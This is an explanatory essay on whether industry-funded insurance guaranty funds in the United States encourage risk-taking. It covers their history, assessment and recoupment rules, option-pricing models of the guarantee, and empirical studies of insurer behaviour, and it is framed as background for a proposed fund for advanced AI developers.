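# Do Industry Bailout Funds Encourage Risk-Taking? The Evidence and What It Implies for AI Catastrophe Funds

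## What an industry-funded guarantee is and who pays for it

An industry-funded guarantee is an arrangement under which the firms in an industry pay certain debts of any member that fails. The best-established examples are the insurance guaranty funds of the United States. When an insurance company fails, the state's fund pays the customers' outstanding claims, up to a limit, and charges the cost to the insurers still in business. In their first fifty years, the funds for property and casualty insurance (home, car, liability and workplace-injury cover) paid about $35 billion over nearly 600 insolvencies, according to the National Conference of Insurance Guaranty Funds (NCIGF), which coordinates them. In 2025, Ben Gil Friedman proposed a similar arrangement for developers of the most advanced AI systems.

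The usual objection to such schemes is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. Whether industry funds have this effect is an empirical question, and the name "bailout fund" confuses it because "bailout" can mean two things. A fund may pay a failed firm's customers, or the people the firm harmed, while the firm closes and its owners lose their investment. Or it may put money into the firm so that the firm and its owners stay in business.

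US guaranty funds pay customers and victims rather than rescuing firms. Roger Schmelzer, the new president of the National Conference of Insurance Guaranty Funds (NCIGF), joked in Insurance Journal's *They're involved with policyholders every day yet too few people know how* (2006) that no other industry "funds a 'bail-out' program for its customers". Firms are sometimes rescued too, outside the funds. *Insurer Failures* (1987), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, records that officials of the fund system and the insurance trade said regulators and the industry would work something out if a giant insurer got into trouble. They cited the car insurer Geico, which the industry had "bailed out" because it feared the consequences of a liquidation.

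Owners who expect to lose everything if their firm fails have more reason to be cautious than owners who expect a rescue. But a fund may still encourage risk-taking. Bohn and Hall (1999) argue in *The Moral Hazard of Insuring the Insurers* that customers who know the fund will pay them have less reason to care whether their insurer is sound.

A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it is liable for. Losses beyond its assets do not deter it, with or without a fund, because somebody else will bear them. A fund shifts at least some of those losses from the unpaid customer or victim to other firms. The sum that each firm must pay in is its assessment. Most funds use post-event funding, which means they collect assessments only after a firm has failed. New York uses advance funding, where firms pay into a reserve before any failure.

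### Origin in state law

Wisconsin created the first state fund in 1935, for workers' compensation (insurance that pays employees injured at work), and by 1960 a handful of states had similar funds for workers' compensation or car insurance. The push for a general system came from Washington after a run of insurers that covered high-risk drivers failed in the mid-1960s and left accident victims unpaid. In 1966 Senator Thomas Dodd introduced a bill for a federal guaranty fund. The insurance industry and the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of state insurance regulators, opposed it. According to GAO, they argued that it would intrude on the states and force successful insurers to subsidize the claims on insolvent ones.

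Senator Warren Magnuson introduced a broader bill in May 1969. The NAIC formed a committee the next month, and by December it had adopted a model act for states that would make solvent insurers pay the claims against insolvent ones. Thirty-three states had funds by mid-1971, and all but three had them by the end of 1974. Congress never created a federal fund.

The funds were established by state laws, which Bohn and Hall describe as closely based on the NAIC model. The commissioners proposed that model because they feared a federal takeover, and Schmelzer gave the same account on behalf of the funds' national body. Abramson, Sastry and colleagues (2025) mistakenly write in *Insurance Guaranty Funds* that a 1969 federal statute established the funds, though this does not affect their empirical results. Papers that a Juneau lawyer, Eastaugh (1970), sent to the Alaska legislature in April of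 that year show that two rival federal bills were still before a Senate committee.

Those papers also show that Magnuson's bill would have let a federal corporation lend to troubled insurers to prevent their liquidation, which is a bailout in the full sense. With few exceptions, the state funds created instead do not have this role.

### From distress to payment

Suppose a home insurer runs short of money after a bad hurricane season. The state insurance commissioner first places the company under supervision, which requires it to take specified corrective steps or get approval for certain transactions. Its policies stay in force, and it keeps paying claims. If supervision fails, the commissioner asks a court in the insurer's home state for an order of rehabilitation. Under that order, the commissioner takes over the company's assets and its directors' powers, and tries to restore its finances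 or sell parts of the business.

The guaranty fund usually does not pay policyholders' unpaid claims while their insurer is in rehabilitation, according to NCIGF's *Insolvencies. . . An Overview*. In most states, the fund's trigger, the condition that must be met before it pays, is a court order of liquidation with a finding that the company is insolvent. The original model act of 1969 left open the possibility that rehabilitation could also trigger payment. According to NAIC's *Guaranty Funds/Associations*, a chapter of its handbook for the officials who wind up insurers, the later wording rules out using the money "as bail-out funds" to rehabilitate a company. A few states still require only a finding of insolvency.

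Once the court orders liquidation, the commissioner, now acting as liquidator, sells the insurer's assets and deals with its creditors. The fund takes over the claim files and starts paying claims, often within 60 to 90 days. It also takes over the defence of lawsuits that the insurer was handling for its customers. Cover typically ends about 30 days after the order, and customers must find a new insurer themselves.

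The protection is partial. It covers only policies from licensed insurers, with an exception in New Jersey, and claimants must usually use up any other insurance first. Most states limit payment to $300,000 per claim, or to the policy's limit if that is lower. NCIGF's *Claims Parameters* (2025) lists limits of $100,000 in Tennessee and New Mexico, $1 million in New York and $5 million in Michigan. Several states have raised the limit for homes. Florida adds $200,000 for damage to a home and its contents, and California allows up to $1 million for a dwelling. Injured workers receive their full benefits in nearly every state. Most states also either refuse to cover policyholders whose net worth exceeds a threshold, usually $25 million or $50 million, or make them reimburse the fund.

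Anyone whose claim exceeds the limit can seek the rest from the failed company's estate, which is whatever assets remain, and the fund can seek repayment of everything it has paid out. Recoveries tend to be small and slow. Liquidations commonly take a decade or more. Bohn and Hall cite earlier work by Hall which found that, after expenses, liquidators handed over an average of 37 cents for each dollar of assets the insurer had held before it failed; Abramson and colleagues cite a later figure of 33 cents. Until the late 1970s, the funds generally had to wait until the liquidation ended to receive any money from the estate. Most states now require an "early access" plan, which the liquidator must normally submit within 120 days, so that the fund gets cash sooner and has less to collect from other insurers. Even so, estates supplied only about 31% of the cash that came into Florida's fund between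 2018 and 2022.

### How the fund charges the survivors

When an insurer fails, the other insurers in the state cover the shortfall. Each pays in proportion to its share of the premiums written there in the lines of insurance the fund covers. A company with 2% of that market pays 2% of the bill, however risky it is. Many states split the fund into accounts, commonly one for cars, one for workers' compensation and one for everything else, so that car insurers pay for failed car insurers.

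Every state except New York caps what the fund can take from an insurer in one year. NCIGF's *2025 Summary of Property and Casualty Insurance Guaranty Fund Statutes* shows that the cap is usually 2% of the insurer's premiums, but 1% in nine states. GAO counted twenty states at 1% in 1987, so the caps have risen. The cap is meant to keep one insurer's failure from endangering healthy ones. Any amount an insurer owes above the cap carries over to the next year.

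An example with invented numbers shows how this plays out. An insurer fails and leaves a shortfall of $200 million in a state where insurers write $4 billion of premiums a year. A surviving firm has 5% of that market, or $200 million of premiums, so its share of the shortfall is $10 million. With a 2% cap it can be made to pay only $4 million a year, and if nobody's premiums change it needs three years:

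| Year | Firm pays | Firm still owes | All insurers pay | Shortfall left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $4m | $6m | $80m | $120m |
| 2 | $4m | $2m | $80m | $40m |
| 3 | $2m | $0 | $40m | $0 |

With a 1% cap the same firm would need five years.

The table holds the firm's share fixed at 5%, but the sources differ on whether the share stays fixed. Abramson and colleagues describe it as set by premiums in the year or two before the insolvency. According to NCIGF's summary, nearly all states use premiums from the calendar year before each assessment, and only South Carolina uses the year before the insolvency. The difference may be slight for the first payment, but if NCIGF is right, a firm that shrinks after that would pay a smaller share of the remaining cost.

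The caps also limit how much the whole system can raise. Schmelzer said in 2006 that all the funds together could collect almost $7 billion if they assessed at the maximum. A 1980s industry study that GAO reviewed found that the funds could handle the failure of any single large insurer, but that the largest failure, Aetna's, would take 97.9% of their combined nationwide capacity.

When claims come due faster than capped assessments can cover them, a fund can borrow against future assessments. Florida's fund, FIGA, did this after United Property & Casualty failed in 2023. It approved an emergency assessment of 1% a year on covered policies other than car insurance, to continue until it had repaid its bonds. The charge lasted about three years. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that FIGA was ending it two years early, after a quiet hurricane season and no further insolvencies, and that this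 would save as much as $650 million. The savings go to policyholders because, in practice, they had been paying the charge.

### Who finally pays

Insurers pay first, but the law nearly always lets them recover some or all of the money from someone else, which is called recoupment. In the NCIGF summary, 21 states let insurers build the cost into their ordinary prices, 15 give them a credit against the tax they owe on premiums, and 7 have them add a separate surcharge to customers' bills. The other 7 combine these methods or offer a choice.

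The tax credit is often 20% of the assessment each year for five years. If the firm in the example owes enough premium tax to use the credit, it would recover its $10 million and lose only the interest. At an interest rate of 5%, it would lose about $1.3 million, and the state's taxpayers would cover the rest. In Louisiana, Texas and Virginia the credit is 10% a year, so firms recover the money more slowly.

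With a surcharge, the firm may lose even less. If it adds 2% to the bills of customers who pay $200 million a year, it collects $4 million, which covers its yearly assessment. Florida's insurers could either collect the 1% from policyholders or pay it themselves, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Florida regulator approves 1% fee to cover guaranty association claims* (2023). On a typical Florida home premium of about $3,066, the charge is about $31 a year, and few households would switch insurers to avoid it.

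Insurers are less certain to recover the cost through ordinary prices. Many states require the regulator to approve a rate increase, and Abramson and colleagues point out that approval can be slow and the permitted increase too small to cover the cost. Insurers may also avoid raising prices for fear that households will reduce their cover. For these reasons, Abramson and colleagues describe the tax credit as the least burdensome method for insurers.

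So the industry advances the money for an "industry-funded" guarantee but may not bear the final cost. GAO concluded in 1987 that recoupment passes the cost of a failure to the policyholders of other insurers or to taxpayers, and noted a fairness concern that homeowners might be subsidizing payments to large commercial customers. Concern about incentives is as old as the funds. In the Senate committee paper that Eastaugh forwarded in 1970, the drafters considered the hope that insurers facing assessments would press regulators to prevent failures. They questioned whether insurers would bother, since they could pass most of the cost on to the public at ten or fifteen cents a policy.

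## Why a guarantee can make risk pay

The moral hazard argument is less about the insurers that pay for a failure than about the one that might fail. It has four premises:

1. Limited liability caps the owners' losses. They can lose what they put into the firm, but they do not have to pay its remaining debts.
2. Without a guarantee, customers would respond to risk. They would leave a shaky insurer or demand a lower price for its policies.
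3. The guarantee removes this pressure, because customers expect payment whether or not the insurer survives.
4. The firm's payments to the fund do not rise with its own risk.

If all four hold, owners keep the gains from a risky decision while other people bear part of the losses.

### A gamble that loses money but pays the owners

Suppose an insurer has assets of 100 and owes its policyholders 90. If it plays safe, the owners' stake is worth 10. It could instead take a gamble that is equally likely to leave it with assets of 130 or 60. Those outcomes average 95, so the gamble has an expected loss of 5.

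| | Plays safe | Gamble succeeds | Gamble fails | Gamble on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assets | 100 | 130 | 60 | 95 |
| Insurer pays policyholders | 90 | 90 | 60 | 75 |
| Owners keep | 10 | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Unpaid claims | 0 | 0 | 30 | 15 |

The gamble doubles the owners' expected payoff, from 10 to 20. Others can expect to lose 15, which is the owners' gain of 10 plus the 5 that the gamble destroys.

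Without a fund, the policyholders bear the 15. If they expected the gamble, they would demand to pay 15 less for their policies. That would leave the owners with 5, so they would not gamble. If a fund covers the claims in full, policyholders have no reason to demand a discount, and the 15 falls on other insurers and whoever reimburses them. The fund could deter the gamble by charging the owners 15 for taking it. They would then again expect 5 from gambling, compared with 10 from not gambling, and would refuse.

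### Objections to the premises

When a firm fails, limited liability does not protect its owners from losing its future profits, which economists call its franchise value. Suppose these profits are worth F to the owners. Playing safe gives them 10 + F. The gamble gives them an even chance of keeping F, so it is worth 20 + F/2 on average. They will therefore refuse the gamble if F exceeds 20.

More generally, let S be the unpaid claims if the gamble fails, p the chance that it fails, and D the value it destroys on average. Owners refuse the gamble when F is greater than S − D/p, which in the example is 30 − 5/0.5 = 20. Unless the gamble is very wasteful, the franchise must be worth nearly as much as the unpaid claims to deter the owners. Franchise value can therefore restrain a profitable insurer from a modest gamble, but it is much less effective when the unpaid claims could be enormous or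 when the firm is already in trouble and has few future profits to protect.

Capital also restrains owners. If the insurer had assets of 150 and the gamble still raised them by 30% or cut them by 40%, it could pay its policyholders even after losing. The owners would bear the whole expected loss of 7.5, so they would refuse. With these odds, they accept only if assets are below about 129. Wu describes capital requirements and credit ratings as the two main safeguards for US property insurers. Regulators may also close an insurer before its capital runs out. In *Asset Pricing Models and Insurance Ratemaking*, the insurance economist J. David Cummins acknowledged that the basic theory omits early closure and lost future profits, and suggested adding them.

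Customers may also not respond to an insurer's risk even without a fund. Many cannot judge an insurer's finances, and an insurer can move into riskier investments after collecting their premiums. A person hit by an insured driver did not choose the driver's insurer. If nobody would have reacted to the risk, a fund removes no pressure on the insurer to be careful. The owners may still gamble because limited liability caps their losses, but the fund only changes who bears the rest.

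A guarantee doesn't end all pressure from customers, either. If their insurer failed, limits and exclusions would leave some of them exposed to loss, and all would have to find a new insurer. Customers of life insurers, which have separate guaranty funds, may have acted on such worries. The Cato Institute's *Policyholder Runs, Life Insurance Company Failures, Insurance Solvency* examined a group of failed life insurers, all but one of which had lost assets, premiums or both during 1990. Premiums at one of them, Executive Life, had been falling since 1986. Falling sales can have other causes, so this evidence is only suggestive.

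Bohn and Hall explain why even a partial loss of customer discipline could matter. An insurer collects premiums now and pays claims later, so selling a policy resembles taking out a loan. In a competitive market, premiums minus operating costs equal the present value of expected claims. Investors would charge a nearly insolvent insurer a high interest rate, if they lent to it at all, and regulators might notice if it sold assets. But it can raise cash by selling more policies and underestimating the claims that will follow. Without a guarantee, it would have to cut its prices sharply to attract buyers who feared it would fail, but a guarantee lets it borrow from policyholders at close to the risk-free interest rate.

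The last premise, that payments to the fund ignore risk, is true of most funds but not all. *Insurance Guaranty Schemes in a Contingent Claims Setting* (Schmeiser and Wagner, 2011) reports that a German life insurer's contribution depends on its capital relative to the regulatory requirement. Charges based on premium income can even reward risk. The paper cites earlier work by David Sommer, who pointed out that a risky insurer has to sell its policies more cheaply, so it pays the fund less than a safe insurer with the same business.

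### The guarantee as an option

A put option is the right to sell something at a fixed price on a fixed date. Limited liability gives an insurer's owners such a right, because they can hand over the firm's assets, whatever those are worth, to cancel its debts. In the example, the option is worth 30 if the gamble fails, since the assets are then worth 60 and the debts are 90, and nothing if the gamble succeeds, so its average value is 15. The owners' stake equals assets minus debts plus the option, or 95 − 90 + 15 = 20.

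Without a fund, policyholders give the owners this option, and would charge for it if they understood it. A fund takes the policyholders' place. If its charges ignore risk, the owners can make their option more valuable by taking more risk, at no cost to themselves.

The economist Robert Merton worked out the price of such a guarantee for bank deposits in *An Analytic Derivation of the Cost of Deposit Insurance and Loan Guarantees* (1977). If the bank's assets are worth less than its deposits when supervisors next examine it, the guarantor loses the difference. A put option would pay the same amount, so Merton could apply the standard formula for pricing options. The price rises with the volatility of the bank's assets (how much their value fluctuates) and falls as the bank's capital increases.

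These differences can be large. *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance*, by Acker and Jacewitz, estimates the annual price of a guarantee for four issuers of stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. The issuers' capital averaged about 0.9% of assets, compared with roughly 9.5% at banks. The estimated price ranged from almost nothing to nearly 13 cents per dollar, depending on the issuer and the date.

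### Cummins's formula for guaranty funds

A bank knows what it owes its depositors, but an insurer cannot be sure how large its claims will be. Cummins (1988), in *Risk-Based Premiums for Insurance Guaranty Funds*, therefore extended the option approach to firms whose assets and liabilities both fluctuate. In its basic form, the value of the guarantee is:

G = L·e^(−rτ)·N(−d₂) − A·N(−d₁)

where

d₁ = [ln(A/L) + (r + σ²/2)τ] / (σ√τ) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√τ

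A is the value of the insurer's assets, L is the value of its liabilities, τ is the time until the claims are due, and r is the interest rate after inflation. N is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns d₁ and d₂ into probabilities. The first term is the value of the claims the fund would pay, weighted by a risk-adjusted probability that the insurer cannot pay them. The second term is the value of the assets the fund would receive in those cases.

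The remaining symbol, σ, measures the combined risk of assets and liabilities and is given by σ² = σ_A² + σ_L² − 2ρσ_Aσ_L, where σ_A and σ_L are the volatilities of assets and liabilities and ρ is the correlation between them. If assets tend to rise when claims rise, ρ is positive and the guarantee is cheaper.

For the insurer with assets of 100 and liabilities of 90, a one-year horizon and an interest rate of zero, the formula gives:

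| Combined volatility (σ) | Value of the guarantee | Value of the owners' stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.71 | 10.71 |
| 20% | 3.59 | 13.59 |
| 30% | 7.01 | 17.01 |

Raising volatility from 10% to 30% makes the guarantee about ten times as valuable. More capital lowers its value, to 0.70 with assets of 120 and volatility of 20%. Under a flat assessment, insurers with the same premium income would pay the same amount in all these cases. Cummins proposed a risk-based charge equal to the guarantee's value for each insurer, so that owners who took more risk would pay for it.

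Cummins also derived formulas for an insurer exposed to sudden catastrophe losses and for a single batch of policies whose claims gradually run off. All three versions assume that the fund will certainly pay, but a real fund with capped assessments might not.

Later models added regulators. *Fair Insurance Guaranty Premia in the Presence of Risk-Based Capital Regulations* (Duan and Yu, 2005) extended the approach to many periods and included capital rules. *Capital Forbearance, Ex Ante Life Insurance Guaranty Schemes, and Interest Rate Uncertainty* (Hwang, Chang and Wu, 2015) modelled a regulator that gives a weak insurer a grace period to rebuild its capital. In this model, the leniency greatly increased the cost to the fund.

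### Why paying for other firms' failures does not price a firm's own risk

Under post-event funding, an insurer's own chance of failing has no effect on its bill. Schmeiser and Wagner, citing work by Li-Ming Han and colleagues, note that charges collected after a failure cannot be truly risk-based, because the failed insurer may have been the riskiest and usually doesn't pay them.

An assessment can even make gambling slightly more attractive. Suppose there is a 10% chance that another insurer fails, in which case the insurer in the example must pay 4. If it plays safe, its expected assessment is 0.4, and its owners' expected payoff falls from 10 to 9.6. If it gambles, it survives to pay only half the time, so its expected assessment is 0.2, and its owners' expected payoff falls from 20 to 19.8. The assessment therefore raises the owners' expected gain from gambling from 10 to 10.2.

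The effect is likely to be small in practice because assessments are small. The Cato Institute's *Should Feds Regulate Insurance Company Solvency* puts US property and liability assessments at 0.01% of premiums in 1980 and at most 0.46% in any year of that decade. Recoupment reduces the cost further. A flat charge collected in advance would not solve the problem either. If owners paid 2 whatever they did, they would expect 8 from playing safe and 18 from gambling, still a difference of 10.

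Post-event assessments could also encourage risk by weakening the firms that survive. *On the Economics of Postassessments in Insurance Guaranty Funds* (Bernier and Mahfoudhi, 2010) presents a model in which the payments raise the other insurers' default rate. Owners with less capital left have less to lose from a gamble. However, Hwang and colleagues cite a 1972 argument that post-event funding gives insurers a reason to support sound supervision, a possible benefit that depends on insurers monitoring one another.

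### How different charges change insurers' choices

Schmeiser and Wagner modelled a fund that collects a fixed percentage of premiums in advance. If insurers cannot pass the charge on to policyholders, their owners lose money, which they can recover by putting less capital into the firm, down to the legal minimum. If policyholders pay the charge and it exceeds the value of the protection, they have reason to switch to cheaper, less safe insurers. The model covers one period and ignores taxes and transaction costs.

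Dong, Gründl and Schlütter (2013), in *The Risk-Shifting Behavior of Insurers under Different Guarantee Schemes*, compared flat and risk-based charges directly. In their simulations, an insurer collects premiums and then divides its money between stocks and safe assets. With a flat charge, its owners do best with everything in stocks, whether the rate is 1% or 10% of premiums. More surprisingly, the same is true of a risk-based charge set at the fair price, meaning the expected cost to the fund. Only much higher charges changed the insurer's choice:

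| Charge as a multiple of the fair price | Share in stocks, fixed insurance price | Share in stocks, competitive market |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | not given | 100% |
| 2.5 | 90% | 82% |
| 3 | 70% | 66% |
| 4 | not given | 50% |
| 5 | 40% | not given |

Once the charge was high enough to reduce risk, policyholders in the competitive market were better off than under a flat charge that raised the same amount, even though their insurance cost more.

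This seems to conflict with the worked example, where a charge equal to the expected shortfall was enough. Dong and colleagues explain that a fair charge protects only the fund. Policyholders can still lose money if the fund runs out, and owners can gain at their expense. But the fund in the model starts with capital of 40, equal to the insurer's initial liabilities, so it should rarely run out.

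The assumed investment returns probably matter more. Stocks in the model grow by an average of 5% a year, against 2.2% for safe assets, and owners care only about the average. They would prefer stocks even if the insurer could never fail, so the fund has to charge far more than its expected cost to deter them. The gamble in the worked example loses money on average, so a fair charge is enough to stop it. The multiples in the table are best read as a product of these assumptions rather than a guide to what a real fund should charge.

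The model also leaves out restraints on risk-taking. It covers a single period, so owners have no franchise value to protect, and no regulator limits the insurer's investments. But it makes risk-based charges look more effective than they would be in practice, because it assumes the fund can predict how much risk the insurer will choose. A real fund would have to measure that risk, and an insurer would have reason to hide it. The model also has only one insurer. Dong and colleagues expect that adding others would create cross-subsidies between firms and a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm gains by taking more risk although all would do better if none did.

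## What insurers did once their policyholders were guaranteed

Option theory predicts that a guarantee with flat charges will make risk more attractive to an insurer's owners. Franchise value, capital rules and supervision discourage risk, and theory alone cannot show which effect is stronger, so economists have studied what US insurers actually did. Their work bears on two separate claims. The first is that a guarantee raises risk across the whole industry, at sound insurers as well as weak ones, and the second is that it lets insurers close to failure gamble with money they could not otherwise raise.

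Either claim could be true without the other. For example, sound insurers that expect years of profit might ignore a new fund while a few close to failure exploit it. An industry-wide increase in risk-taking should appear in ordinary insurers' accounts soon after a state creates its fund, whereas gambling near failure should appear only in weak insurers' accounts, perhaps years later.

### Riskier investments after the fund laws

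States adopted guaranty fund laws for insurers at different times. If insurers take more risk after their own state acts, and not before, the fund is a more plausible cause than a national trend. Federal deposit insurance began across the United States in 1934, so comparing banks before and after that date makes it hard to separate its effect from everything else that was changing. Mayers, Lee and Smith (1996) gave this difference as a reason to study insurers in their working paper, *Guaranty Funds and Risktaking*.

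The published version of *Guaranty funds and risk-taking* (Lee, Mayers and Smith, 1997) compared property and liability insurers' investments before and after the guaranty fund laws. Insurers' portfolios became riskier after enactment, but the increase was statistically significant only among stock insurers, which belong to shareholders, and not among mutual insurers, which belong to their policyholders.

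This is the most direct evidence that guaranty funds changed behaviour, because it compares insurers with and without a fund. But the comparison is weaker than it could be because most of the laws were passed close together. Bohn and Hall (1998), in *The Costs of Insurance Company Failures*, count 35 states with funds by 1971, although the last state did not act until 1982. Much of the before-and-after comparison is therefore between the late 1960s and the early 1970s, and anything else that pushed insurers towards riskier assets in those years could look like an effect of the funds. Many insurers also sell in several states but hold a single pool of investments, so the guarantee did not begin on a single date for them.

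The contrast between stock and mutual insurers partly answers this worry. A change in the bond market or in inflation should have affected both, whereas the owners of stock insurers had more to gain from a guarantee. Still, a statistically significant change in only one group does not prove that the two responded differently, because the mutuals' response could have been similar but harder to detect.

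Investments are also only one part of an insurer's risk. In Cummins's formula, the value of the guarantee depends on the insurer's capital, how uncertain its claims are, and whether its assets and claims rise and fall together. An insurer that bought more shares could offset the added risk by holding more capital or buying more reinsurance (insurance for insurers). A riskier portfolio is therefore evidence of risk-taking, but it does not show that the insurer became more likely to fail.

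### Why mutual insurers might respond less

Grace, Klein and Phillips (2003) explain in *Insurance Company Failures* why Lee and colleagues had reason to expect a difference between stock and mutual insurers. A shareholder can sell at once if a riskier strategy raises the share price, but a mutual's policyholder cannot sell an ownership stake separately from the policy, so any gain is harder to turn into cash.

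A mutual's policyholders also own the insurer, so they gain if its gamble succeeds. But as customers they lose if it fails and the fund does not cover their whole claim, whereas a stock insurer's shareholders have no such claim to lose. If a mutual fails owing a business $1 million in a state that limits payment to $300,000, the business must seek the other $700,000 from whatever the liquidator can recover.

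The last reason is that policyholders can do little to supervise a mutual's managers, which makes it costly to give those managers freedom to take risks. A mutual would have to bear those costs to exploit the guarantee.

Consistent with this, Grace and colleagues found in their own data that failed mutuals cost the guaranty funds less than failed stock insurers, after allowing for size, debt and type of business. This could mean that mutuals had gambled less before failing, but mutuals may be more cautious with or without a fund.

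### Thinner reserves and insider ownership

An insurer can also take risk by setting aside too little for future claims. These reserves are estimates, and a low estimate makes the company look better capitalized than it is. In *Property-Casualty Insurance Guaranty Funds and Insurer Vulnerability to Misfortune* (1996; journal version 1999), Lee and Michael Smith concluded that insurers cut their reserves after states enacted guaranty fund laws.

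Lee and Smith examined the loss ratio, which is the cost of claims, including estimates of claims still to be paid, divided by premiums. If an insurer collects $100 and expects claims of $70, the ratio is 70%. If it lowers its estimate to $65 without any change in the real risk, the ratio falls to 65% and its reported profit rises by $5. They found that enacting a fund was associated with a significant fall in a state's loss ratio for commercial multi-peril insurance, a package of cover for businesses. The evidence for homeowners' insurance was weaker. State regulation, investment yields and time trends did not explain the fall.

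A lower loss ratio can also come from higher prices. Insurers might raise prices to recover their assessments, but Lee and Smith calculated that the drop was too large for that to explain. Another possibility follows from the moral hazard argument. If customers had been demanding a discount from financially weak insurers, a guarantee would let those insurers charge more, and the ratio would fall even if they estimated their claims honestly. The insurers would still have benefited from the guarantee, but the lower ratio would not prove that they had hidden their liabilities.

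In 1999, David Downs and David Sommer used the shares held by insurers' own managers and directors to test two hypotheses. Under the risk-subsidy hypothesis, insiders who own more of the company have more reason to take risks the fund subsidizes, because they collect more of the gain. The monitoring hypothesis is that a fund might restrain risk because insurers share the cost of failures and so watch one another. According to Dong and colleagues, Downs and Sommer found that funds led stock insurers, especially those with little capital, to take more risk.

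That result connects the two claims because it suggests that the effect is strongest where owners have least to lose. But insiders with large stakes could gain from a gamble even without a fund, because limited liability would still cap their losses. A link between ownership and risk is therefore weaker evidence of the fund's effect than a comparison of insurers before and after the fund was created.

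### How selling policies works as borrowing

When an insurer close to failure borrows from its customers by selling more policies, the price of a policy determines the interest rate the insurer pays. Suppose investors normally earn 5% a year, and an insurer sells a policy whose fair price, after operating costs, is $1,000. The expected cost of the claims is $1,050 if they come due in one year and $1,276 if they come due in five.

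The insurer cuts the price to $900 to attract customers quickly. The table shows what it promises to pay in return for that $900, and what it would promise if customers offered only $700 because they feared a 30% chance of receiving nothing.

| | Claims due in one year | Claims due in five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected claims | $1,050 | $1,276 |
| Yearly interest rate at a price of $1,000 | 5% | 5% |
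| Yearly interest rate at $900 | 16.7% | 7.2% |
| Yearly interest rate at $700 | 50% | 12.8% |

The guarantee makes the $900 price possible. A longer delay before claims lowers the yearly cost of a given discount and gives the insurer more time for its luck to change. Distant claims are also harder to estimate, which makes it easier for the insurer to understate its liability. Lines of insurance with long delays are called long-tail lines.

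Bohn and Hall point out that even an insurer with no prospect of recovery can keep operating by selling underpriced policies and using the premiums to pay older claims, as in a Ponzi scheme. The owners may gain nothing, but the managers keep their salaries until the company collapses. Price-cutting can also harm sound competitors. The economist Edward Kane described how insolvent "zombie" lenders took business from healthy ones and weakened them during the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when hundreds of US mortgage lenders failed. Bohn and Hall thought guaranty funds might create zombie insurers, but did not test this.

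### How insurers grew before they failed

Bohn and Hall looked for this kind of borrowing in the accounts of 135 property and casualty insurers that failed between 1987 and 1995. They measured how much each insurer's premiums grew, after inflation, from the third year before it failed to the year before it failed. At more than 35% of the insurers, premiums grew by over 50% in those two years.

Small companies often grow quickly, so Bohn and Hall matched each failed insurer with four surviving ones of similar size in the same year. Fast growth was less than half as common among the 540 survivors as among the insurers that failed.

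They then examined what the fast-growing insurers had been selling. They compared these insurers with surviving insurers that had grown equally fast, to check whether fast growth alone explained the findings.

| Group | Long-tail share three years before | Long-tail share one year before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failed, grew by over 50% (47 insurers) | 31% | 70% |
| Failed, grew more slowly (87) | 63% | 60% |
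| Survived, grew by over 50% (187) | 45% | 48% |
| Survived, grew more slowly (350) | 44% | 45% |

Only the fast-growing insurers that later failed moved sharply into long-tail lines. After controlling for size, ownership and debt, the combination of fast growth and later failure still accounted for a shift of 39 percentage points. This estimate is imprecise because there were only 47 such insurers, and a conventional margin of error runs from about 4 to 74 points.

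Most of the increase came from car liability insurance, which pays people the insured driver injures. Its share of premiums at these insurers rose from 15% to 40%. Liability cover for businesses rose from 16% to 26%, but that change was not statistically distinguishable from the change at slow-growing failed insurers. Bohn and Hall suggest that businesses care more about an insurer's health because their claims more often exceed the fund's limit. Businesses are also better informed.

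The importance of car insurance weakens the argument about long delays. Bohn and Hall's 1998 study of failure costs left car liability out of its long-tail group, which included workers' compensation, medical malpractice, products liability and other liability. Guaranty funds made about 40% of their payments for that group by the end of the second year, compared with 66% for all other lines. The insurers that grew before failing were therefore borrowing mainly through a type of policy that the study classed with the faster-paying lines. This growth in car insurance is still consistent with customers not worrying about failure, but less so with insurers buying time.

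The slow-growing insurers that failed already had 63% of their business in long-tail lines three years before failure, compared with 44% for survivors. Their claims may simply have been harder to predict. Insurers with a heavy concentration in such lines can fail even if they did not expand into them quickly.

### Whether the guarantee caused the growth

The pattern fits the moral hazard argument, but Bohn and Hall acknowledge that insurers might have behaved the same way without guaranty funds. Their study starts from companies that failed and has no comparison group of insurers without a fund. In a comment published with the paper, David Scharfstein gave the example of the airline People Express, whose revenue grew by nearly 25% in the year it went bankrupt, although no guaranty fund protected its customers.

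Fast growth can also cause an insurer's weakness rather than result from it. An insurer that honestly underestimates its claims will charge too little, attract customers, and discover its losses later. Its accounts would show rapid growth followed by failure, just like those of an insurer that knew it was gambling. The two cases differ in whether the insurer was already in trouble when it began to grow.

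Bohn and Hall's regressions provide little evidence that weak insurers grew fast to save themselves. Among the failed insurers, those with more debt relative to assets three years before failure were no more likely to grow fast; the estimated relationship was negative but not statistically significant. Among surviving insurers, those with more debt were significantly less likely to grow fast. These results count against the claim but do not refute it. A failing insurer may understate its claims and so appear to have more capital than it does, and some insurers may have got into trouble only after the date of these accounts.

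The other discussant, Christopher McGhee of the investment bank Marsh and McLennan Securities, questioned whether customers knew about the guarantee at all. In about half the states, rules stopped insurance agents from telling them that a guaranty fund existed. McGhee divided customers into four groups:

1. Some do not think about an insurer's finances. They may see car insurance as a kind of tax and look for the lowest price.
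2. Some care about its finances but do not know about the fund, and rely on credit ratings.
3. Some feel safe because they know about the fund or assume that the government will step in.
4. Sophisticated buyers know about the fund but also about its limits and delays, so they still want a sound insurer.

Only the third group behaves as the moral hazard argument requires. If most of the new car insurance customers belonged to the first group, weak insurers could have borrowed from them cheaply even without a fund. Some people in the third group might also expect a government rescue if there were no guaranty funds. For them, a fund would have replaced an informal guarantee with a formal one, so it would have changed behaviour less than it appears.

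Scharfstein was more persuaded, chiefly by evidence on regulation. Bohn and Hall found that fast growth before failure was less common in states whose insurance departments had more money or staff per insurer based there. A 10% larger budget was associated with a 0.9% lower probability of fast growth, and 10% more examiners with a 2% lower probability. Of the four measures of resources they tried, two gave results significant at the 5% level, one was significant only at the 10% level, and one was not significant. Among surviving insurers, the effect of the budget was about a fifth as large, and none of the results was significant.

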